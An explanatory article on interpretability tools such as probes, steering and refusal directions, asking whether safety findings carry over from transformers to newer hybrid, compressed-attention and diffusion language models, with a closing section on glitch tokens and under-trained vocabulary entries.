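# Safety-relevant findings that depend on transformer internals, and how long they are likely to hold

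## The parts of a transformer, and what it means for a finding to depend on one

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Most language models since the late 2010s have been transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Interpretability researchers study which properties of a text these networks represent internally, in what form, and how those representations affect what the model writes. They do this partly for safety. If a model represents a request as harmful, or its own answer as false, a tool that detects this could warn of a problem that the written answer would not reveal.

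According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers developed and tested the field's methods mostly on transformers that generate text from left to right. The survey lists as an open problem whether the findings are specific to transformers or apply to neural computation more generally. This matters in practice because recent models have replaced several of the transformer's parts.

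### One sentence through the network

Take the unfinished sentence "The boys near the car", which calls for a plural verb such as "greet".

The tokenizer, a fixed program, splits the text into tokens and assigns each one an integer. Here it would probably produce five tokens, one per word, though it would split a rare word into several. The network receives only the integers, not the letters.

Next comes the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The row for each token becomes the starting value of that token's residual stream, a running vector with hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage the vector for "car" holds nothing about boys. Every layer then adds something to it:

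$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream before step $l$, and $F_l$ is the attention or feed-forward layer applied at that step. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this fact. It treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own, where information stays until a later layer removes it.

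Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

where $q_t \cdot k_s$ is the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key at $s$, $d_h$ is the number of coordinates in a query or key, and $r$ runs over all positions up to and including $t$. This is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. The head averages the values $v_s$ with these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the stream at $t$. A head that gives "boys" a large weight from the position of "car" can thus copy the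 plural to the place where the model must choose a verb.

The feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ and the offset $b_1$ turn the vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied to each number separately, and $W_2$ and $b_2$ bring the result back to the width of the stream. The numbers in the long list are the layer's neurons. Many recent models use a gated variant.

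Normalization controls the size of these vectors. In RMSNorm, a common form, the model divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all the vector's coordinates before attention or the feed-forward layer uses the vector. The formula above includes normalization in $F_l$.

Finally, the unembedding matrix turns the last vector at "car" into one score per vocabulary entry, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "greet" gets a higher probability than "greets".

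### Reading a property and changing it

A direction is a vector in the space of a model's activations along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to take the average activation over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict the property from an activation vector $x$. A linear probe with a single direction $w$ computes its score as the dot product $w \cdot x$. Steering changes $x$ to $x + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ablation removes part of the model's computation to see whether its behaviour changes. Researchers may set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over a dataset, or delete only the part of $x$ along a unit direction $v$, which leaves $x - (v \cdot x)v$.

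A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. As Barez and colleagues explain, the information may be left over from earlier processing and play no further role, or the probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. Ablation and steering test whether the model uses the information, but ablation can miss that use because a model that keeps a second copy may behave as before when it loses the first.

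*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) shows how an accurate probe can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires it to keep count of the characters in the current line. The model represents the count along a twisting curve in a space of about six dimensions, and deleting that space hurts its predictions badly only where a line break comes next. A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), and that result alone would wrongly suggest that the model stores the count as a position along a straight line.

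The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best for changing it, even where one direction works for both. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions in three chat models, holding fixed how much each intervention disturbed unrelated text. The directions ranged from the plain difference between class averages to a version corrected for how widely the examples spread within each class. The correction helps a probe, which has to ignore variation unrelated to the concept. Steering worked better closer to the plain difference, and this pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. So evidence that a probe carries over to a new model doesn't show that steering does too.

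### What can outlast a change of model

Suppose a laboratory has a probe that detects plural subjects in model A, and then replaces A with model B. Four things may not carry over to B. The fitted tool is the list of numbers that makes up A's probe. The method is the procedure that produced those numbers, which the laboratory can run again on B. The phenomenon is that models represent whether a subject is singular or plural in a form a linear probe can detect. The fourth is any claim that people base on these findings. Such a claim matters little for grammar, but if the probe detected harmful requests instead, people might claim that it will detect when the model represents a request as dangerous.

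A toy example with two-dimensional activations shows the difference. Model A stores the subject's grammatical number along $(1,0)$, with $+2$ for plural and $-2$ for singular. Along $(0,1)$ it stores an unrelated property, such as whether the text is formal ($+1$) or casual ($-1$). Model B stores the same two properties rotated by 90 degrees, so grammatical number lies along $(0,1)$. Both models process the same four prompts.

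| Prompt | Activation in A | Activation in B | A's probe on A | A's probe on B | Rotated probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural, formal | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| plural, casual | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| singular, formal | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| singular, casual | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | −2 | 1 | −2 |

A's probe is the vector $(1,0)$. On B, its scores carry no information about number and instead track formality, with the sign reversed. Only one rotation takes every point in the second column to its partner in the third, and it sends $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$. This rotation turns the probe into $(0,1)$, which separates plural from singular perfectly in B. Fitting the rotation requires no labels, only activations from both models on the same prompts. A researcher who has labels can instead run the method again on B. The average plural activation there is $(0,2)$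 and the average singular one is $(0,-2)$, so the difference points along $(0,1)$. The method and the phenomenon therefore carry over to B, but the tool, A's probe, does not work there unless it is rotated.

Setting normalization aside, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating a transformer's residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two training runs to produce the same coordinates. Further training of a single model can also change the directions that represent its features. Barez and colleagues warn that methods for comparing models may then count an old feature as new because its direction has changed.

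This matters for the safety claim because the old probe still returns scores of 1 and −1 on B, as the table shows, so nobody watching the monitor would see that anything had gone wrong. Barez and colleagues describe the same danger in deployed tools, where a steering vector that has stopped working raises no error.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and one may not be an exact rotation of another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they fitted a linear map between the residual streams on unlabeled prompts and used it to transfer tools from one model to the other. One tool was a refusal direction, which makes a chat model decline even harmless requests when added to its activations. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the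 effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%. Random directions had at most 1% of the effect, and a direction transferred with a map fitted only on school mathematics problems had 2%.

Their explanation is coverage: the texts used to fit the map must vary in the property, even if nobody labels it. In the toy example, if the map can be any linear map instead of a rotation, and we fit it only on texts where number is always zero, the data determine where $(0,1)$ should go but not where $(1,0)$ should go.

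The map saves little work for refusal, because a researcher could use the same prompts to build the direction directly in the new model. Armstrong and colleagues value it mainly as evidence that the two models' mechanisms correspond. All 11 models are also transformers, so the experiment tests whether the tool depends on the individual model, but not whether it depends on the architecture. Sadeghi and Becker, who fitted their maps on neutral text, found that probes, which read a model's activations, transferred better than steering directions, which change them. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of those pairs were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

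### What a finding may depend on

A finding depends on a part of the model, or on a step in its training, if changing that one thing would make the finding fail or take a different form. There are seven candidates:

- The tokenizer. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters by combining the lengths of whole tokens. A model that received one character at a time would have no token lengths to learn.
- The attention rule. Softmax makes each head hand out a total weight of exactly one, whether or not any earlier token is relevant. Findings about where heads direct their attention may reflect that constraint.
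- The residual addition. Researchers can split an output into contributions from separate layers because the layers add. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further and traces the success of linear probes to constraints in the architecture.
- The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights in training. The widely used Adam scales its step for each weight separately, so it can favour particular coordinates where the architecture itself favours none.
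- Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Much of what researchers know about refusal concerns habits that models acquire here.
- The training data. A model can only represent distinctions that its data reward.
- The task of predicting text. Haiku has a reason to count characters because line breaks are among the things it must predict.

Experiments that change one item and hold the other six fixed are expensive, and a new model generally changes several at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which change was responsible. An earlier change of architecture shows this.

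### A precedent: single neurons in recurrent networks

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time and store all their information about earlier text in a state of fixed size. In the most popular type, the LSTM, each memory cell has its own gates, which control how much of the old value is kept and how much new input is let in at each step. One cell can therefore hold one fact over a long stretch of text.

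Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs character by character on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code. One cell's activation started high at the beginning of each line and fell until the next line break. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units byte by byte on 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on a single unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. Fixing that unit at a positive or negative value also set the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

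The most careful of these studies, *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), zeroed each of an LSTM's 1,300 units in turn and tested whether the network still preferred the right verb form. Two units stood out, one for singular subjects and one for plural. Without the plural unit, accuracy on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92% to 48%, about the level of guessing. When the verb was close to its subject, accuracy held up after the loss of any single unit, because the network also used many other units to track whether a nearby subject was singular or plural.

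Transformers represent the same properties, but in the places where people first looked, single cells mostly no longer track them. Haiku represents the character count that one LSTM cell tracked as a curve in six dimensions, which many attention heads build together. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models represent sentiment as a direction spread over many coordinates of the residual stream. Deleting that direction removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a set of film-review sentences, so the models were using it. Nobody could have moved Radford's unit into GPT-2, but GPT-2 still represented sentiment, and changing one quantity could still change the tone of its output.

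Architecture may explain the difference. An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, which makes the individual cell a natural unit, while no operation in the residual stream singles out a coordinate in this way. But Radford's network also processed bytes rather than tokens, and was trained on product reviews rather than the general web text used for GPT-2, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of architecture, input format and training data.

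A comparison inside one transformer gives much stronger evidence that the separate treatment of each coordinate is what matters, because the model, data and tokenizer stay the same. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same sort of agreement task, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured how many units the model needed to keep its preference for the right verb when every other unit of that kind was held at its average value. About 200 feed-forward neurons were enough. A nonlinear function acts on each of these neurons separately, and the matrix $W_2$ then mixes them together to produce the layer's output. The model needed roughly 100 times as many units when they were coordinates of those outputs. Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, came to a similar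 view of neurons by studying transcoders, which are networks that researchers train to imitate a feed-forward layer with more interpretable features, on the assumption that the layer's own neurons are too tangled to study. In late layers, more than half of the feature activations came from features that closely matched a single neuron of the original model.

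## Which parts of the transformer recent models have replaced

Developers have changed attention more than any other part, because it needs a lot of computation and memory on long texts. An attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. While the model writes, each attention layer also keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache. Many models from 2026 accept up to a million tokens, and at that length both the number of comparisons and the cache are large.

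Developers reduce attention's compute and memory use mainly in two ways. Hybrid models replace most attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a fixed-size state as the LSTM did. Other models keep attention in every layer, but each token attends to only part of the earlier text or to a compressed version of it. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's catalogue of mostly open-weight models (those whose trained weights anyone can download), lists about 90 models from 2026, and about a quarter of them contain recurrent layers. The table shows some of the main releases.

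| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Layers that move information between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | February | 62 full attention |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | Alibaba | February | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 attention |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA | March | 40 Mamba-2, 8 attention |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April | 41 compressed attention, 2 sliding-window attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June | 48 Mamba-2, 12 attention |
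| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 69 Kimi Delta Attention, 24 attention |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | August | 36 Gated DeltaNet, 12 sparse attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | September | 38 compressed attention, 2 sliding-window attention |

The developers' documents match these counts where they give any. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 and 24 layers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one attention layer in every four. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives a total of 108 layers, but 48 of those are feed-forward. People who call the Nemotron models "mostly Mamba-2" are counting only the layers that move information between tokens.

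Yang and colleagues introduced Gated DeltaNet in 2024, and the Qwen Team first used it in Qwen3-Next, a side branch of the Qwen family. Qwen3.5 brought it into the main line (Raschka, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026), and Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 kept the same pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers to one full-attention layer. Qwen is one of the most widely used open-weight families, so researchers who download its newest models now study hybrids. Other developers have also adopted Moonshot's recurrent layer. Upstage, Z.ai and Ant Group released models with it between July and October, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with 36 of these layers and 12 full-attention layers.

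### How a recurrent layer carries text forward

Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023, and NVIDIA uses its successor, Mamba-2. At every token, a Mamba layer shrinks its stored state and adds new input to it, an update called the selective scan:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t\,x_t\,B_t$$

Here $x_t$ is one coordinate of the layer's input at token $t$, and $h_t$ is the short vector the layer stores for that coordinate. The entries of $A$ are negative and fixed after training, so $e^{\Delta_t A}$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the old state. The layer computes the step size $\Delta_t$ and the write vector $B_t$ from each token, which is why the scan is called selective. A large $\Delta_t$ erases most of the old state and writes the new input strongly, while a $\Delta_t$ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. To produce its output, the layer takes the dot product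 of $h_t$ with a vector $C_t$, which also depends on the token.

Suppose the state for "The boys near the car" is again a single number that starts at 0. Let $A = -1$ and $B_t = 1$, and let $x_t$ be $+1$ at a plural noun, $-1$ at a singular noun and 0 elsewhere. At "boys" the layer uses $\Delta_t = 2$, so the state becomes 2. At "near", "the" and "car" it uses $\Delta_t = 0.05$, and the state falls to 1.90, 1.81 and 1.67. The state is still positive when the model predicts the verb, so the model writes "greet". If the layer had also used $\Delta_t = 2$ at "car", the state would have ended at $-1.76$, and the model would have written "greets".

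This is close to what an LSTM's gates do, but an LSTM computes its gates partly from its own previous output, so it has to process a text one step at a time even in training. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ from the current token's vector alone, which lets it process all positions of a training text in parallel. Earlier layers have already added context to that vector, so $\Delta_t$ can still be small at "car" because "near" came before it.

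Gated DeltaNet stores a matrix in each head and uses it as a lookup table from keys to values. As the Qwen Team describes it, the layer first multiplies the whole matrix by a decay factor between 0 and 1 at each token. It then looks up the value that the matrix returns for the token's key and subtracts it from the token's own value. It adds a fraction of this difference to the matrix under the same key, an update called the delta rule. Finally, it reads the matrix with the token's query to get the output. For example, if the matrix returns 5 for a key, a new token has the same key with the value 2, and there is no decay, a layer that simply added new values to old ones would return 7 for that key. The delta rule returns 2 if it writes the whole difference, and 3.5 if it writes half.

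Kimi Delta Attention differs from Gated DeltaNet only in its decay. Gated DeltaNet applies one decay factor to a head's entire matrix, whereas Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each coordinate of the key, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains. A head can therefore keep some information for a long time while quickly discarding the rest. These factors act on each coordinate separately, as an LSTM's gates do, which is a reason to look for meaning in single coordinates of the state.

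### Fixed-size state and direct access

The dimensions in NVIDIA's report show how much memory a hybrid saves. Each Mamba-2 layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra has 256 heads, and each head stores 64 × 128 numbers. The 48 Mamba-2 layers together store about 100 million numbers, however long the text is. The 12 attention layers together store 6,144 numbers for every token. Their cache becomes larger than the Mamba state after about 16,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it is about 60 times as large. If all 60 layers used attention, the cache would be five times as large.

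The saving comes with a loss of exact recall. Each recurrent head in Kimi K3 stores a 128 × 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Its keys have 128 coordinates, so at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another. Once the head has stored more than 128 keys, a query for one key also brings back parts of the values stored under others. Developers therefore keep some attention layers, which can read any earlier token directly. In the seven hybrids from 2026 that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares, the median share of attention layers is one in four.

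For anyone who studies the model's internals, the more important difference is that a recurrent state has no separate entry for each token. An attention layer computes a token's key and value once and never changes them, whereas a recurrent layer in Kimi K3 overwrites its state at every token, according to LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models. The method in *TokenGate* (2026), which speeds up models by discarding less useful tokens, can delete single tokens from the attention layers' caches in Qwen3.5, but not from a Gated DeltaNet state. An interpretability researcher who wants to remove one token's influence from such a state would have to run the layer again without that token. The recurrent layers also have no attention weights to inspect.

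Hybrids do not seem to perform worse than models with full attention in every layer. The Qwen Team trained three versions of a 28-layer model on the same 480 billion tokens and tested them on nine benchmarks. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8%, compared with 49.9% for the full-attention model and 51.2% for a hybrid that combined full attention with layers that attended only to the last 128 tokens. The team says the comparison does not show which component produced the gain.

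Many transformers use rotary position embeddings, which tell an attention layer how far apart two tokens are. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a hybrid without position embeddings, and Kimi K3 also omits them from its attention layers. When the Qwen Team tried omitting them, it made little difference during pretraining, but after post-training, the version without them much more often failed to stop writing. Comparing only the pretrained models would have missed this effect.

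### Attention over compressed text

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models without recurrent layers, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Both models use two kinds of compressed attention. Compressed sparse attention merges each short block of tokens into one cache entry, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. A small scoring network ranks these entries for each new token, which attends only to the top-ranked ones. Heavily compressed attention merges much longer blocks and skips the ranking. In both kinds, each token can also attend to the most recent tokens in uncompressed form. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers of V4-Flash select the top 512 entries, and another 20 use a cache compressed 128 to 1. At a context length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that its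 predecessor, V3.2, needs.

An attention weight in these layers therefore applies to a block of tokens. Once "boys" is no longer among the recent tokens, it shares an entry with its neighbours, so a researcher cannot tell from that entry's weight which word mattered.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides the network into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. According to Raschka, the decoder layers take their keys and values for distant text from the encoder's final output. In an ordinary transformer, each layer computes them from the residual stream at its own depth.

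### Experts, lookup tables and the optimizer

Most large models have also split the feed-forward layer into many separate feed-forward networks, called experts. In this design, called mixture-of-experts, a small router scores the experts and sends each token through only the few with the highest scores, so neurons in the other experts do nothing for that token. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts per token, and Nemotron 3 Ultra selects 22 of 512.

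Some models have a second kind of embedding table, for n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. An ordinary embedding table gives "car" the same starting vector after "the" as after "cable". An n-gram table adds a vector that depends on the last few tokens together. Qwen's vocabulary of 248,320 entries allows more than 60 billion pairs, too many for each to have its own row. The model therefore uses a fixed formula, called a hash function, to assign each combination to a row that many others share. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about 320 million rows, which contain 51 billion parameters. The Qwen Team found that larger n-gram vocabularies kept improving the model's predictions of text, but that its benchmark scores levelled off. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in a memory called Engram, and a model that Meituan released in November has about 135 billion in n-gram tables. An ordinary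 transformer needs attention in its early layers to combine neighbouring tokens, so findings about where that happens may not hold in these models.

The optimizer has changed too. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use Muon for most weight matrices, where earlier models used Adam. Muon adjusts each update to have about the same size in every direction it affects, and rotating the coordinates rotates the update in the same way. Any bias toward particular coordinates that comes from Adam should therefore be weaker in these models, although both developers still use a variant of Adam for the embedding table and the output layer.

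DeepSeek-V4 also replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones, so it differs from its predecessor in attention, residual stream and optimizer.

### Models without recurrent layers

MiniMax tried a recurrent hybrid in 2025 with M1, then returned to full attention with M2 that October. M2.5 and M2.7 kept full attention in early 2026, and Raschka describes M2.5 as having a "fairly classic design". But M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, and its successor in October uses it in all 60. Neither has any recurrent layers, so MiniMax has not returned to recurrence since M1.

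Other developers have also released models without recurrence. IBM's Granite 4.1, released in April, has 64 layers of full attention. Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's 816-billion-parameter model from October combine full attention with sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Z.ai released a hybrid in August, but its GLM-5.4, released in November, again uses attention throughout.

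### How a diffusion language model fills in text

All the models discussed so far generate text from left to right. Diffusion language models, such as the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA from 2025, change this order but usually keep the transformer's layers. During training, a special mask token replaces a random share of the tokens in each text, from almost none to all of them, and the model learns to predict the hidden tokens.

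The model generates text from a row of masks. Suppose it has to continue "The boys near the car" with three tokens. In the first pass it predicts all three, perhaps giving "greet" a probability of 0.6 in the first place, "the" 0.9 in the second and "guy" 0.3 in the third. It keeps "the", its most confident prediction, and leaves the other two masked. In the second pass it predicts those two again, now with "the" as context, and keeps "greet". In the third pass it fills in "guy". Real systems often fill in several tokens per pass, which can make them faster than models that write one token at a time.

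Attention in these models usually runs in both directions, so the activation at "car" can depend on words to its right. The activation also changes from one pass to the next, so anyone fitting a probe must choose a pass as well as a layer and a token.

### What has stayed the same

All the models in the table still read tokens from a fixed vocabulary rather than raw bytes. Vocabularies in Raschka's catalogue range from 65,536 entries in small models by Liquid AI to 262,272 in one by Zyphra. The hybrids fall within this range. Kimi K3 has about 160,000 entries, and the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) gives about 131,000 for the Nemotron tokenizer. The models also keep a running vector for each token, even where developers have widened it or changed how layers add to it, so a researcher can fit a linear probe to a hybrid in the same way as to a transformer.

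Training still has two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens of text, and DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion for each V4 model. In post-training, both developers trained their models on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Both also trained several specialist models and combined them by training a single model to match the specialists' predictions for each token of its own answers. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning included safety tasks. Hybrids, like transformers, thus get much of their safety training after they have learned to predict text.

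### What closed laboratories do not publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish the architectures of their strongest models. The study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku described attention heads, so that model has attention, but Anthropic may build its newer models differently. Details can be missing for other developers' models too. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* mentions a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, previewed in July, whose attention layout was still undisclosed.

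The public record describes models somewhat behind the most capable ones. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. If a safety-relevant finding holds in transformers but fails in hybrids, outsiders cannot tell which result applies to a closed model. The laboratory that built the model can test this, but everyone else has to rely on what the laboratory chooses to report.

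## Glitch tokens and other vocabulary entries that were barely trained

A tokenizer's vocabulary can contain entries that almost never appeared in the model's training data. When such an entry makes the model misbehave, researchers call it a glitch token.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the best-known examples by accident. They were grouping the token embeddings of GPT models into clusters, and they looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster to see what its members had in common. The same few odd strings kept turning up, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space), " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. When they asked ChatGPT about the strings, it could not repeat them. It returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as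 "182".

A version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions behaved more strangely. Some of its replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you", and others were insulting. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it answered "You're a jerk." Its replies also varied between runs at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token and should give the same answer every time.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary and retested the failures on ChatGPT, where 374 still failed. They judged 241 of these "merely confused" and about 133 "truly weird". Most of the merely confused tokens were pieces of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". By mid-February 2023 OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT.

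### Why an entry stays untrained

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Any string that recurs often enough gets an entry. In a follow-up post, *solidgoldmagikarp iii glitch token archaeology*, Rumbelow and Watkins traced " SolidGoldMagikarp" to a Reddit user and strings such as "quickShip" to the software behind an online shop. The algorithm also keeps the intermediate strings it forms while building longer ones, so the vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" as well as " TheNitromeFan".

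A single document can be enough to add entries to a model's vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long entries in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a code model, to one file that repeated Latin filler text to illustrate the maximum length of Java variable names.

The developers then train the model, often on different and more carefully filtered text. If that text never contains " SolidGoldMagikarp", the model never uses the corresponding row $e_i$ of its embedding table, and the row's gradient is zero at every step. The row stays at its small starting value unless the optimizer applies weight decay, which shrinks it by a factor slightly below one at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, for example, 100,000 steps reduce an unused row to about 5% of its original length.

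The unembedding matrix behaves differently, because the softmax involves every vocabulary entry at every step. Let $u_i$ be the row that produces the score for token $i$, $h$ the final vector at some position, and $p_i$ the probability the model gives to token $i$ there. If token $i$ is not the correct next token, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the row to

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i - \eta\, p_i h$$

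If a vocabulary entry is never the correct next token, its output row gets only updates that push it away from the model's final vector. All such rows therefore drift in a similar direction, away from the average final vector, and the model learns to give these tokens very low scores.

A request to repeat a glitch token can therefore fail for two reasons. The model receives a vector that it never learned to interpret and that is similar to those of other untrained tokens, and it has also learned never to write the token. This explanation doesn't fit every string on the 2023 list equally well. For instance, a colleague of Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that GPT had read the website of the person behind " petertodd", so the model had probably seen the name.

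Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer support the explanation. The table gives some of Land and Bartolo's results. For each model, they tested the 2% of vocabulary entries that looked most suspicious, except for some that cannot be tested by prompting, and counted those the model almost never produced when it should have.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
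|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built on its training data | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

The clearest comparison is between GPT-NeoX and OLMo, which use the same tokenizer. Only GPT-NeoX was trained on the data used to build that tokenizer, and OLMo has almost 18 times as many vocabulary entries confirmed as barely trained. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" was confirmed as barely trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

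### Finding the entries from the weights

Land and Bartolo's method has three steps, the first of which needs only the tokenizer. They decode each entry to text and encode the text again. If a different token comes back, no ordinary input can produce the entry, and they set it aside as unreachable. They also set aside entries that contain only some of a character's bytes.

Next they rank the remaining entries by an indicator computed from the model's weights. Most models have separate matrices for input and output, and there the indicator is simply the length of the input row, $\lVert e_i \rVert$, which is close to zero for an entry the model never read. Other models use one matrix for both jobs, an arrangement called tied embeddings. The updates from the output side then reach the shared row at every step, so its length is no longer a reliable sign. Land and Bartolo instead use the direction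 in which untrained rows drift. They average the rows of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later, to get a reference vector $u_{\text{ref}}$, and compute

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

A value near zero means that the row points the same way as the unused ones.

The last step is to give the model repetitive prompts that should make the candidate token the obvious continuation, and to confirm the candidate if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

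OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare the indicators with actual token counts. The two correlated strongly over the whole range of frequencies. Checking only the top 2% of candidates found about nine in ten of the tokens found by checking the whole vocabulary. However, the length indicator depends on weight decay. An earlier version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output rows instead.

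Land and Bartolo tested 24 models and found under-trained entries in all of them, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, had the lowest count, with 6 confirmed out of 1,280 tested. This doesn't show that hybrids avoid the problem, because Jamba's vocabulary also had 1,542 untrained special entries and its output probabilities were often unusually close to one. Land and Bartolo suggest that these high probabilities may be an effect of the architecture.

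### Current models

Models from 2026 still mishandle many vocabulary entries. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every vocabulary entry in ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and two versions of Gemma 4. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and a token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By that standard, glitch tokens make up 12% of Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, the lowest share of the ten, and 19.5% of Mistral-7B's, the highest.

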